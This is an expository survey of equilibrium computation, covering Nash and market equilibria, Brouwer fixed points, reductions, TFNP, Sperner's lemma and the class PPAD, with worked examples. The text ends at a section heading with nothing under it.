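# Equilibrium and Fixed-Point Computation as a Shared Bottleneck in Economics, Games and Optimisation

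## What an equilibrium is and what it means to compute one

Equilibrium computation is the study of how to find a stable state of a game, market or other system, and how long finding it takes. In a game, a stable state is a choice of strategies in which no player wants to change their own. In a market, it is a set of prices at which demand does not exceed supply. Mathematicians proved decades ago that such states exist under broad conditions, but their proofs gave no fast way to find one, and nobody has found one since. *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (Yannakakis, 2008) describes many equilibria of games, markets, neural networks and models of evolution in the same form, as solutions of an equation x = F(x). Such a solution is called a fixed point because F maps it to itself.

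### Games

In a finite game, each of k players chooses from a finite set of pure strategies, and a payoff function uᵢ gives player i's payoff for every combination of strategies. A combination is a pure Nash equilibrium if no player can get a higher payoff by switching alone. Some games have no pure Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The loser could always have won by showing the other side, so no combination is an equilibrium.

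The way out is to let players randomise. A mixed strategy xᵢ is a probability distribution over player i's pure strategies, and the expected payoff is the average over all combinations:

Uᵢ(x) = Σ x₁(s₁) · x₂(s₂) ⋯ xₖ(sₖ) · uᵢ(s₁, …, sₖ).

A Nash equilibrium is a profile of mixed strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. We only need to check deviations to pure strategies, because a mixed strategy earns a weighted average of what the pure ones earn. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads with probability 1/2. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium.

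Much of the theory concerns a looser notion, the ε-approximate equilibrium. With payoffs between 0 and 1, this is a profile in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating. Suppose that in matching pennies a win pays 1 and a loss 0, and that the player who wants a match plays heads 55 per cent of the time while the other plays each side half the time. The other player earns 0.5 but could earn 0.55 by always playing tails, so the profile is a 0.05-approximate equilibrium.

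A profile with a small ε can still be far from every exact equilibrium. If action A always gives a slightly higher payoff than action B, then "everyone plays B" has a small ε but is as far as possible from the only exact equilibrium, in which everyone plays A. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) gives such an example, and treats payoff error and distance to an exact equilibrium as separate measures of accuracy.

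### Markets

In an exchange economy nobody produces anything. Trader i arrives with an endowment eᵢ, a list of the amounts she owns of each of n goods. At prices p = (p₁, …, pₙ) her endowment is worth p·eᵢ, and she demands the bundle xᵢ(p) that she likes best among those she can afford. Adding up what everyone wants and subtracting what there is gives the excess demand

z(p) = Σ xᵢ(p) − Σ eᵢ.

The prices p form a market equilibrium if everyone buys a best affordable bundle and no good has positive excess demand, so zⱼ(p) ≤ 0 for every good j. Doubling all prices also doubles every budget, so only relative prices matter, and economists usually scale prices to add up to 1. If all traders spend their whole budgets, then p·z(p) = 0 at any prices, which is called Walras's law. A good in excess supply at equilibrium must therefore have a price of zero.

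In a market with two traders, Ann owns one sack of grain and always spends a third of her money on grain and the rest on oil. Ben owns one cask of oil and always splits his money evenly between the two goods. At equal prices they want 5/6 of a sack and 7/6 of a cask between them, so oil is short and grain is left over. At prices of 3/7 for grain and 4/7 for oil, they want one of each. Finding these prices takes one line of algebra. With thousands of goods, a change in one price shifts the demand for all the others, and correcting one shortage can create another.

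### Continuous maps

The last object has neither players nor goods. Let K be the cube [0,1]ⁿ or the simplex, which is the set of all lists of n non-negative numbers that add up to 1. (A mixed strategy is a point of a simplex, and so is a scaled price list.) Let f be a continuous map that sends every point of K to a point of K. Brouwer's theorem, from the early twentieth century, is the statement that

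for every continuous f: K → K there is a point x in K with f(x) = x.

Stretching, folding or shifting the shape within its original boundary, without tearing it, always leaves at least one point where it began. This can fail if the shape has a hole. For example, a quarter turn of a ring moves every point, because the centre of the turn lies in the hole.

In one dimension, the proof is short and gives an algorithm. The difference f(x) − x cannot be negative at 0 or positive at 1, so it equals zero somewhere in [0, 1]. The algorithm evaluates the difference at the midpoint, keeps the half on which the sign changes, and repeats, halving the interval at each step. In two or more dimensions, a single sign no longer determines which half to keep, so this method no longer works.

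The input to the computational Brouwer problem is a tolerance ε and a program that calculates f, and the goal is to find a point x that f moves by at most ε. This input is much richer than a game. As *How hard is it to solve a problem* in Communications of the ACM explains, a game is just a set of players and some matrices, whereas a Brouwer instance needs an algorithm that can do a calculation at every point of the space.

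### Fast algorithms and reductions

A computational problem consists of possible inputs, called instances, and the solutions to each. For games, an instance is a list of payoffs and a solution is any one equilibrium. The solution must be written in finite form, which is awkward in games with three or more players because their equilibria can involve irrational numbers. Computing an ε-equilibrium instead avoids this difficulty.

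An algorithm runs in polynomial time if, for some constants c and k, it stops within c·nᵏ steps on every input of length n. P is the class of problems that have such an algorithm. The definition ignores constant factors because the rate of growth soon matters much more as n increases. *Computing Equilibria* (Roughgarden, 2009) illustrates this by comparing 100n² with n!, the number of ways to order n things. At n = 25, the first is 62,500 and the second is more than 10²⁵. Faster machines also help much less when the number of steps grows exponentially. Doubling a machine's speed lets a quadratic algorithm handle inputs about 1.4 times as long in the same time, but an algorithm that needs 2ⁿ steps can handle inputs only one unit longer.

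Two of Roughgarden's examples show the divide between problems with and without known fast algorithms. The first is to match 1,000 medical graduates with 1,000 hospitals so that no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. For n graduates and n hospitals, the Gale–Shapley algorithm does this in roughly n² steps, although there are n! possible matchings. The second is to choose a committee of 15 from 150 employees so that no two members dislike each other. There are more than 10¹⁵ possible committees. The general task is the clique problem, which is to find k vertices in a given graph that all have edges to one another, or report that there are none. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for it.

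A computer can still check a proposed clique committee quickly by going through the pairs. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. (Textbooks usually define P and NP for yes-or-no questions, but the search versions suit equilibria better.) Whether every problem in NP is also in P remains open. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he did not expect a proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine".

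Nobody can yet prove outright that clique is hard, so theorists use reductions to compare problems with each other. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a pair of polynomial-time translations. R₁ turns an instance of A into an instance of B, and R₂ turns any solution of that new instance into a solution of the original. A fast algorithm for B therefore gives a fast algorithm for A, which applies R₁, solves the new instance, and applies R₂ to the solution. The total time stays polynomial because R₁ cannot write an instance longer than the number of steps it takes. For example, if R₁ takes n² steps on an input of length n, the new instance has length at most n², and an algorithm for B that takes m³ steps on inputs of length m solves it in at most n⁶ steps. If A reduces to B and B reduces to C, then A reduces to C.

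A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Clique is NP-complete, along with tens of thousands of other problems. An NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. Roughgarden, like most writers at the time, also took NP-hardness as a sign that no method is much faster than trying all the possibilities, but that interpretation is now out of date. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm for 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem of satisfying a logical formula, and Fortnow gave its running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For n variables, the exponent is of order n·log log n / √(log n), which grows more slowly than the n of brute force. The running time is still far above any polynomial, so the core meaning of NP-hardness is unchanged.

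When two problems reduce to each other, a fast method for either one also solves the other, once the inputs and outputs are translated. Games, markets and continuous maps share a bottleneck in this sense, because finding Nash equilibria, market prices and Brouwer fixed points all reduce to one another in their general, approximate forms. A proof that one of these problems has no fast method would therefore apply to all three. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) adds a problem about correlated equilibria to this group. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator recommends actions and no player gains by disobeying. A polynomial-time algorithm finds one if the game is given as an explicit payoff table. But in polytope games, where each player picks a point from a region with flat faces, finding even an approximate correlated equilibrium is equivalent to finding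 a Nash equilibrium.

### Why finding an equilibrium is probably not NP-hard

Clique is NP-hard, but there is good reason to think that nobody can prove the same of finding a Nash equilibrium.

A game always has an equilibrium, whereas a clique instance may have no solution. A total search problem is one whose solution always exists and can be checked quickly, and *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* (Fleming, Göös and colleagues, 2026) defines TFNP as the class of all such problems. Deciding whether a solution exists is therefore trivial, and the whole challenge, according to *An unholy trinity* (2024), is finding one. Factoring an integer is another example, because the prime factors always exist and are easy to check by multiplying them together.

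Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game with rational payoffs is in TFNP. This is because there is always an equilibrium whose probabilities are fractions of length polynomial in the size of the game, and one can check a candidate by comparing each player's expected payoff with the payoff from each pure deviation. With more players, finding an ε-Nash equilibrium is also in TFNP.

Nimrod Megiddo and Christos Papadimitriou, who introduced the class, showed in 1991 that if TFNP contains an NP-hard problem, then NP = coNP. The second class, coNP, concerns proofs of the answer "no". NP = coNP would mean that whenever the "yes" answers to a question have short, quickly checkable proofs, the "no" answers have them as well. Roughgarden goes through the argument for a different family of games, but it works in the same way for two-player Nash equilibria:

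1. Suppose the Nash problem is NP-hard. Then there is a reduction from clique. R₁ turns a graph G and a number k into a game, and R₂ takes any equilibrium of that game and returns either a k-clique of G or the correct verdict that G has none.
2. Take a graph G that has no k-clique. The game R₁(G) has an equilibrium y all the same, because every game has one, and y has a short written form.
3. Give y to a sceptic. She runs R₁ on G, checks that y really is an equilibrium of the resulting game, runs R₂, and reads off "no clique".
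4. Every step took polynomial time and R₂ is never wrong, so y is a short proof that G has no k-clique.
5. Every problem in NP reduces to clique. Every instance without a solution, of any problem in NP, would therefore have a short proof that it has none.

The argument works as long as y exists, even if y cannot be found quickly. It also needs a slightly loose notion of reduction, in which R₂ may answer "none". Under the strict notion, R₁ must send instances without solutions to instances without solutions, but every instance of a total problem has a solution.

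Hardly anyone believes that NP equals coNP. Some problems have short proofs of impossibility, such as the one Farkas's lemma supplies whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution. For clique, however, it is hard to see how anyone could be sure that a large graph has no clique of a given size without checking most of the candidates. The conjecture that NP and coNP differ is stronger than the conjecture that P and NP differ, but Roughgarden reports that complexity theorists believe it "with equal fervor".

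Equilibria may still be hard to find, because a problem can lie outside P without being NP-hard. The theorem only rules out a proof of NP-hardness, which is the usual evidence that a problem lies outside P. *The Complexity of the Parity Argument* (Papadimitriou, 1994) responded to this obstacle by classifying total problems according to the kind of argument that guarantees their solutions. It introduced PPAD, the class that contains Nash equilibrium.

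### Asking for a good equilibrium

The barrier disappears when the question is about a particular kind of equilibrium. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that, in a two-player game, it is NP-hard to find a Nash equilibrium where each player's expected payoff is at least a given number r, or to report that none exists. Nash's theorem does not guarantee that such an equilibrium exists, so the problem is not total and the argument above does not apply.

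Roughgarden's version of the proof turns a clique instance into a game. Given a graph and a target clique size k, each player picks a vertex and chooses to be "nice" or "mean". Two nice players each get 1 if their vertices share an edge, 0 if the vertices are different and share no edge, and 1 + b if they pick the same vertex, where b = 1/(2k) is a small bonus. If they pick the same vertex and exactly one of them is mean, the mean player gets k and the nice player loses k. In all other cases both get 0. The target payoff is r = 1 + b/k.

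Suppose the graph has a k-clique and both players are nice and choose uniformly at random among its vertices. They pick the same vertex with probability 1/k and adjacent ones otherwise, so each has an expected payoff of (1 + b)/k + (k − 1)/k = r. A player who switches to mean guesses the other's vertex with probability at most 1/k, which gives an expected payoff of at most 1. This is less than r, so the profile is an equilibrium.

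Conversely, any equilibrium that meets the payoff target gives a k-clique. If one player were nice at some vertex with probability above (1 + b)/k, the other could expect more than 1 + b by being mean there, which beats anything a nice strategy can earn. The second player would then only ever be mean, at the first player's favourite vertices, and the first player would stop being nice at them. So in equilibrium neither player is nice at any vertex with probability above (1 + b)/k. Both players must also be nice almost all the time to meet the target, because their payoffs add up to zero whenever someone is mean. Each player must therefore be nice at no fewer than k vertices. A nice choice of a vertex earns r only if the opponent is nice at that same vertex with probability at least 1/k, so each player uses exactly k vertices, and the payoffs reach r only if all k are neighbours of one another.

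The same game shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether some equilibrium has a high total payoff. If the total is at least 2r, at least one player gets at least r, and the same argument applies to that player. So an economist who wants to predict one possible outcome of a game, and will accept any equilibrium, has a total search problem, but the problem is NP-hard for a planner who wants to know whether the players could do well in equilibrium, even with the same payoff tables.

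## How games, markets and optimisation problems turn into fixed-point problems

Finding an equilibrium, when any one will do, can be turned into finding a fixed point of a map. The map takes a candidate solution and corrects what is wrong with it. In a game, it shifts probability towards actions with higher payoffs. In a market, it raises the prices of goods in short supply, and in an optimisation problem it takes a step that lowers the objective. A solution needs no correction, so it is a fixed point. It is harder to show that every fixed point is a solution, because several corrections could cancel out and leave a non-solution unchanged.

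### Nash's map

Nash's first existence proof relied on a theorem by Shizuo Kakutani about maps that can take several values at one point. A year later, Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, gave a simpler proof directly from Brouwer's theorem. For a profile x of mixed strategies, let xᵢⱼ be the probability that player i gives to pure strategy j. Player i's gain from switching to j while the others carry on as before is

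gᵢⱼ(x) = Uᵢ(j; x₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(x),

where x₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's strategies. Nash's map T sends x to the profile with probabilities

T(x)ᵢⱼ = (xᵢⱼ + max{0, gᵢⱼ(x)}) / (1 + Σₗ max{0, gᵢₗ(x)}).

The numerator adds each strategy's positive gain to its probability, and the denominator rescales the player's probabilities to sum to 1. T is continuous, and the set of all profiles is closed, bounded and convex, so T has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem.

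If x is an equilibrium, no gain is positive, so T adds nothing, divides by 1 and leaves x unchanged. Conversely, suppose that T(x) = x. Player i's payoff is a weighted average of what her pure strategies earn, so at least one strategy j that she uses earns no more than the average. T adds nothing to j's probability and only divides it by the denominator. Since this probability is positive and does not change, the denominator must be 1, so none of her strategies offers a positive gain. The same holds for every player, so x is an equilibrium.

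Take a game with these payoffs, the row player's first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

If the column player chooses Left with probability q, Top earns 2q and Bottom earns 1 − q, which are equal at q = 1/3. If the row player chooses Top with probability p, Left earns 1 − p and Right earns p, which are equal at p = 1/2. The only equilibrium is therefore (1/2, 1/2) for the row player and (1/3, 2/3) for the column player.

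Under uniform play, Top earns 1 and Bottom earns 0.5, so the row player averages 0.75 and would gain 0.25 by switching to Top. T therefore raises her probability of Top to (0.5 + 0.25)/1.25 = 0.6. Left and Right both earn 0.5, so T leaves the column player's strategy unchanged. The row player was already using her equilibrium strategy, but T changes it because an even mix is not a best reply when the column player is not yet using the equilibrium strategy.

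### The price map

Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu published their proof that markets have equilibria in 1954, and according to the Econometric Society both of them had been reading Nash's. For the exchange economy described earlier, a simple version of the map is

T(p)ⱼ = (pⱼ + max{0, zⱼ(p)}) / (1 + Σₖ max{0, zₖ(p)}).

The fixed-point map for a market raises the price of every good in excess demand and then scales all prices to add up to 1. Etessami and Yannakakis (2010), in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points*, write this map and the one for games in the same form, with excess demand in place of a player's gain from changing strategy.

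If every good were short in proportion to its price, T would raise all prices by the same percentage and the scaling would return them to their starting values, with every market still out of balance. Walras's law rules this out, since p·z(p) = 0 whenever traders spend their whole budgets.

Wilkins (2018), in *Fixed Point Theorems and Economic Equilibria*, uses Walras's law to give a short proof that every fixed point of T is an equilibrium. Suppose that T(p) = p but some good is in excess demand. Then the denominator is greater than 1, so a positive price can stay the same only if T also adds something to it. Every good with a positive price must therefore be in excess demand, which makes p·z(p) positive and contradicts Walras's law. So no good is in excess demand at a fixed point, and the prices form an equilibrium. Conversely, T adds nothing to equilibrium prices, so they are a fixed point.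 Nash's proof uses the same fact in a different form, that a player's gains, weighted by her probabilities, always add up to zero.

At the edge of the simplex, some price is zero and demand for that good may be infinite. Wilkins avoids this by capping how much of each good a household can demand. If the cap is higher than the total supply, it has no effect at equilibrium, because no household receives more than the total supply there. A household that hits the cap may leave money unspent, so Walras's law weakens to p·z(p) ≤ 0, which is enough for the proof.

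For an example, let trader A own one unit of good 1 and spend 1/4 of her income on it and the rest on good 2. Trader B owns one unit of good 2 and spends half of his income on each good. The excess demand for good 1 is

z₁(p) = 1/4 + p₂/(2p₁) − 1,

which is zero when p₂/p₁ = 3/2, so the equilibrium prices are (0.4, 0.6). At those prices A buys 0.25 units of good 1, B buys the other 0.75, and they take half a unit of good 2 each. At equal prices, by contrast, good 2 is short by 0.25 units and the same amount of good 1 is left over. One step of T gives 0.5/1.25 = 0.4 and 0.75/1.25 = 0.6, which happens to be the equilibrium exactly.

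Other maps also work. Starr (2011), in *Lecture Notes for April 4, 2011*, uses one that also lowers the prices of goods in excess supply. It replaces the numerator with max{0, pⱼ + γⱼzⱼ(p)}, where γⱼ is a positive constant, and divides by the sum of the numerators. This changes the route to the equilibrium but not the fixed points.

### The projected gradient step

In optimisation the task is to minimise a differentiable cost c(x) over a convex set K. The gradient ∇c(x) is the list of slopes of c in each coordinate, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent therefore moves from x to x − η∇c(x), for some step size η > 0. The new point may lie outside K, so the projected version replaces it by the nearest point of K, written Π_K:

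T(x) = Π_K(x − η∇c(x)).

To find the fixed points, we need a test for nearest points. Write ⟨u, v⟩ for the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. A point z of K is the one nearest to w exactly when ⟨w − z, y − z⟩ ≤ 0 for every y in K. To see why, walk a fraction t of the way from z to y. The squared distance from w becomes

|w − z|² − 2t⟨w − z, y − z⟩ + t²|y − z|².

If the inner product is positive, a small t brings us closer to w, so z was not the nearest point. If it is never positive, setting t = 1 shows that no y in K is closer than z. Putting w = x − η∇c(x) and z = x into the test, we find that T(x) = x exactly when

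⟨∇c(x), y − x⟩ ≥ 0 for every y in K.

This means that x is a stationary point: moving from x in any direction that stays inside K does not decrease c to first order. If K is the set of solutions to linear inequalities aₖ·x ≤ bₖ, Farkas's lemma turns this condition into the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions −∇c(x) = Σ λₖaₖ, where every λₖ is non-negative and is zero unless x meets the k-th inequality with equality. Each λₖ measures how strongly the k-th inequality restricts descent.

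With c(x) = x on the interval [0, 1], for instance, the slope is 1 everywhere. From x = 0 the step leads to −η and the projection returns it to 0, which is the minimum. No point in this interval has a zero gradient, so requiring one would remove the guarantee of a solution. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) also proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a cost on a cube has a point where the gradient is even roughly zero. A fixed point of the map is guaranteed to exist, but such a stationary point need not be a minimum. For c(x) = −x² on [−1, 1], the map also fixes 0, where the cost is highest.

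In a min-max problem, one player chooses x from a set X to make c(x, y) small, and an opponent chooses y from a set Y to make it large. The first descends while the second climbs:

T(x, y) = (Π_X(x − η∇ₓc), Π_Y(y + η∇ᵧc)).

At a fixed point, neither player can make a first-order improvement. Daskalakis and colleagues give the example c(x, y) = (x − y)² with both numbers in [0, 1]. It has no exact min-max solution, because the minimiser wants to move x towards y and the maximiser wants to move y away from x. But both slopes are zero wherever x = y, so all those points are fixed points of T, and a maximiser who moves a distance δ from one of them gains only δ². Daskalakis and colleagues showed that, in general, finding an approximate fixed point is equivalent to finding a point where neither player can improve by ε within distance δ. The equivalence holds for δ < √(2ε/L), where L bounds how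 fast the gradient can change.

*Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) also uses fixed points of this map, because checking that a point is locally optimal is computationally hard, whereas checking that T barely moves it takes one evaluation of T. Only the fixed-point version is therefore a total search problem in the sense of TFNP.

### The common form

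The stationarity condition still makes sense if we replace the gradient by any continuous function F that attaches a vector to each point of K. The result is a variational inequality: find x* in K with

⟨F(x*), x − x*⟩ ≥ 0 for every x in K.

By the same test for nearest points, its solutions are the fixed points of x ↦ Π_K(x − ηF(x)). All four problems have this form:

| Problem | Set K | Vector F |
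|---|---|---|
| Game | mixed-strategy profiles | minus the payoff of each pure strategy |
| Market | prices adding up to 1 | −z(p) |
| Minimisation | feasible points | ∇c(x) |
| Min-max | pairs (x, y) | (∇ₓc, −∇ᵧc) |

For a game, the inequality means that if every player switches from x* to another strategy, their gains add up to at most zero, where each player's gain is calculated with the others' strategies held fixed. Letting only one player switch gives Nash's condition. For a market, the inequality is p·z(p*) ≤ p*·z(p*) for all prices p. The right-hand side is zero by Walras's law, so setting every price except good j's to zero gives zⱼ(p*) ≤ 0.

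The projected map for a game has the same fixed points as Nash's map, but the two maps are different. In the example above, with η = 1, the projected map moves the row player from 0.5 to 0.75, while Nash's map moves the row player to 0.6.

Any Brouwer fixed-point problem can also be written as a variational inequality. Given a continuous map f from K to K, let F(x) = x − f(x). A solution x* must satisfy the inequality at every x in K, including x = f(x*), where the left-hand side equals −|x* − f(x*)|². This is non-negative only if f(x*) = x*. Variational inequalities with an arbitrary F are therefore exactly as general as fixed-point problems.

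### Why repeating the map can fail

Yannakakis warns that the obvious algorithm, applying T repeatedly until the point stops changing, does not work for Brouwer maps in general. The example game illustrates the problem. Starting from uniform play, Nash's map raises the row player's probability of Top to 0.72, lowers it to 0.37 and raises it again, while the column player's probability of Left falls to 0.23 and then rises. After 13 steps, the two probabilities have circled the equilibrium once and are 0.55 and 0.51, slightly further from it than at the start.

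To calculate the drift in matching pennies, let the players show heads with probabilities 1/2 + a and 1/2 + b, where the first wants to match and a win pays 1. For small a and b, Nash's map sends (a, b) to roughly (a + b/2, b − a/2). The squared distance from equilibrium grows from a² + b² to about 1.25(a² + b²), so each step takes the players about 12 per cent further away. *The dynamics of 2 by 2 games* (Kitchens, Becker and colleagues, 2008) classifies all two-player, two-strategy games by how Nash's map behaves on them, and puts matching pennies in the "elliptic" class. Gradient steps also spiral away from this equilibrium in *Agentic Markets* (2025), even with a step size of 0.05.

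Prices can also fail to converge when T is applied repeatedly. Suppose we measure both goods in the example market in units half as large, so that each trader owns two units. The economy and its equilibrium prices of (0.4, 0.6) are unchanged, but the excess demands are now twice as large and T overshoots. Starting from equal prices, the price of good 1 runs through 0.5, 0.33, 0.56, 0.30, 0.62, 0.25 and 0.70, with wider and wider swings. HET Website's *Existence of Equilibrium* points out that the existence proof implies nothing about stability. Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz ran into the same difficulty when they studied Léon Walras's own account of a market reaching equilibrium by trial and error. From 1958 they proved convergence for several important kinds of economy, but not in general.

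Minimisation with short enough steps cannot cycle, because each step lowers the objective unless the point is already stationary. With two opposed players, one raises what the other lowers, so the path can cycle. Some maps do converge when applied repeatedly, such as those that bring every pair of points closer together by a fixed factor, but Etessami and Yannakakis note that Nash's maps are not of this kind.

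A better rule might avoid the cycles, but *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) exhibits games in which every dynamic, in continuous or discrete time, fails to converge to the Nash equilibria. Such impossibility results relied on degenerate games, whose payoffs satisfy exact equalities. For all other games, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) proved in *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity* that convergent dynamics exist, though these are probably too hard to compute. They conjecture that an efficiently computable one would make every problem in PPAD easy. In support, they prove that efficiently computing dynamics from any of three families would have similarly implausible consequences.

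### Which way the translations run

Failure to converge is no obstacle to a reduction, which only needs the fixed points to be right. It does need them to be right approximately, since a computer will usually find a point that T moves slightly. For Nash's map this works out well. Suppose that payoffs lie between 0 and 1, that a player has m pure strategies, and that T changes none of her probabilities by more than δ. Let S be the sum of her positive gains. The definition of T gives

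T(x)ⱼ − xⱼ = (max{0, gⱼ} − S·xⱼ) / (1 + S).

Multiply both sides by gⱼ and add up over j. The terms with xⱼ cancel, because the weighted gains sum to zero, and what remains is

Σ max{0, gⱼ}² = (1 + S) Σ gⱼ·(T(x)ⱼ − xⱼ) ≤ (1 + m)·m·δ.

No gain can then exceed (m + 1)√δ. To find an ε-approximate equilibrium, it is therefore enough to find a point that T moves by at most (ε/(m + 1))², using the value of m for the player with the most strategies. This requires only a modest number of extra digits. Etessami's *The Computational Complexity of Games, Equilibria, and Fixed Points* states that computing an ε-equilibrium and finding a point that Nash's map nearly fixes are equally hard.

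That equivalence covers only Nash's maps, a small and special family of continuous maps. A fast method for finding fixed points of any continuous map would also find equilibria quickly, so equilibria are no harder to find than fixed points, but they could be much easier. For example, minimising a convex function also becomes a fixed-point problem under the projected gradient map, and fast algorithms for it exist. To show that equilibria are just as hard, one must turn an arbitrary continuous map into a game or market whose equilibria give the map's fixed points. Uzawa (1962) took this direction for markets in *Walras' Existence Theorem and Brouwer's Fixed-Point Theorem*, deriving Brouwer's theorem from the existence of equilibrium prices.

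## Following a path to a fixed point: the class PPAD

Applying a map f repeatedly may never lead to a fixed point, but another method always finds an approximate one. It divides the space into small cells and follows a path from cell to cell that cannot return to a cell it has left. The path must therefore end, and it can only end in a cell whose points f barely moves, but it can be extremely long. The class PPAD consists of the problems that reduce to finding the end of such a path.

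### Sperner's lemma

Cut a triangle into smaller triangles that meet edge to edge, and colour every vertex 0, 1 or 2. The three corners of the large triangle get three different colours, and a vertex on one of its sides gets one of the two colours at the ends of that side. Vertices in the interior can have any colour. Sperner's lemma is the statement that some small triangle then has all three colours. In this example there are nine small triangles, each digit is the colour of a vertex, and edges join neighbouring digits:

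```
         2
       0   2
     0   1   1
   0   1   0   1
```

To prove the lemma, we can think of the small triangles as rooms and every edge between a 0 and a 1 as a door. A room with all three colours has exactly one door. A room with only the colours 0 and 1 has two doors, and all other rooms have none. So anyone who enters a room through a door is either in a three-coloured room or can leave through a second door.

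The outside doors are all on the bottom side, because each of the other two sides lacks either 0 or 1. Going along the bottom from the corner coloured 0 to the corner coloured 1, the colour changes an odd number of times, so the number of outside doors is odd. If you enter through one of them and keep walking, you cannot return to a room you have already visited, because that would take a third door. Since there are finitely many rooms, you either stop in a three-coloured room or leave through another outside door. Each walk that leaves uses two outside doors, and the number of outside doors is odd, so at least one walk ends in a three-coloured room.

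In the example, a walk from the left-hand door goes through three rooms to a fourth, which has all three colours because its corners are the 0 and the 2 in the second row and the 1 below them. A walk from the right-hand door goes through three rooms around the lone 0 in the bottom row and exits through the middle door.

Goldberg (2011), in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*, adds a strip of triangles below the bottom side that all share the corner coloured 1, so that only one outside door remains. In the example, this leaves a single path from the entrance to the three-coloured room and turns the other walk into a closed loop around the 0. He also gives every door a direction by requiring walkers to have the 0 on their left and the 1 on their right, so each room has at most one way in and one way out.

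### Colouring points by where the map moves them

To find a fixed point of a map f on the triangle, we colour each grid point according to how f moves it. Write a point as x = (x₀, x₁, x₂), with non-negative coordinates that add up to 1, so that corner i is the point with xᵢ = 1. Give x a colour i for which f lowers the i-th coordinate. Such an i exists whenever f moves x, because the coordinates still add up to 1 afterwards and cannot all stay level or rise. (If f does not move x, use the largest coordinate.)

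This colouring satisfies Sperner's conditions. At corner i, only the i-th coordinate can fall, so that corner has colour i. On the side where xⱼ = 0, the j-th coordinate cannot fall, so no point there has colour j. By the lemma, some small triangle therefore has all three colours.

Suppose any two points of the same small triangle differ by at most δ in each coordinate, and their images under f differ by at most η in each coordinate. For each colour i, the three-coloured triangle has a corner of that colour, where f does not raise the i-th coordinate. At any other point of the triangle, f raises the i-th coordinate by at most η + δ. The changes in the three coordinates add up to zero, so no coordinate falls by more than 2(η + δ). Every point of the triangle is therefore an approximate fixed point to within 2(η + δ) in each coordinate.

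For example, if f at most doubles distances, then η = 2δ and f moves these points by at most 6δ. A grid with N intervals on each side has δ = 1/N and N² small triangles. An accuracy of 0.001 therefore requires 36 million triangles, and an accuracy of ten decimal places requires 3.6 × 10²¹.

If we make the grid finer and finer, some sequence of three-coloured triangles converges to a fixed point of f, which proves Brouwer's theorem. This limiting step is not an algorithm, because it does not identify which triangles belong to the sequence. As Yannakakis points out, a three-coloured triangle on any one grid may be far from every exact fixed point.

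### END-OF-LINE and PPAD

The walk through doors needs only a known starting place and rules for finding the next place and the previous one. The problem END-OF-LINE keeps these and leaves out the geometry. Its input is a pair of Boolean circuits, S for successor and P for predecessor. (A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates that turns one string of bits into another.) Each of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits is a vertex of a graph, with an edge from v to w exactly when S(v) = w and P(w) = v. The circuits satisfy P(0ⁿ) = 0ⁿ ≠ S(0ⁿ), so no edge leads into the all-zeros string 0ⁿ. The task is to find a string x such that

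P(S(x)) ≠ x, or S(P(x)) ≠ x and x ≠ 0ⁿ.

The task is to find a vertex where a path ends, or one other than 0ⁿ where a path starts. An edge exists only if both circuits specify it, so for any pair of circuits, every vertex has at most one edge in and one edge out. The graph therefore consists of paths, cycles and isolated vertices, and the path from 0ⁿ must end somewhere.

Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete*, give an example with n = 3, in which the numbers 0 to 7 stand for the eight strings:

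| v | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S(v) | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| P(v) | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 7 |

The edges form two paths, 0 → 3 → 1 and 4 → 2 → 5. The solutions are 1, 4 and 5, but only 1 is on the path from the known start, 0.

Papadimitriou's class PPAD is now usually defined as all search problems that reduce to END-OF-LINE. The letters stand for "polynomial parity argument on a directed graph". The parity argument is that every path has two ends, so the total number of ends is even, and if we know one there must be another. A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to PPAD and END-OF-LINE reduces to it. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even with two players.

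Sperner's problem is in PPAD when its input is a circuit that computes the colour of any grid point from its coordinates. Each small triangle has a bit string as its name, and S computes the next triangle from the colours of a few grid points. Finding an approximate fixed point is therefore also in PPAD if f is easy to compute and does not change too abruptly.

Each step along the path takes only one evaluation of each circuit, but a small circuit can describe an enormous graph. For n = 100, a few thousand gates may be enough for S and P, but the path can pass through a large part of the 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰ strings. A computer that took a billion steps a second would need about 40 trillion years to visit them all. Checking the strings one by one, without following the path, also takes exponential time in the worst case.

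### Two algorithms that follow paths

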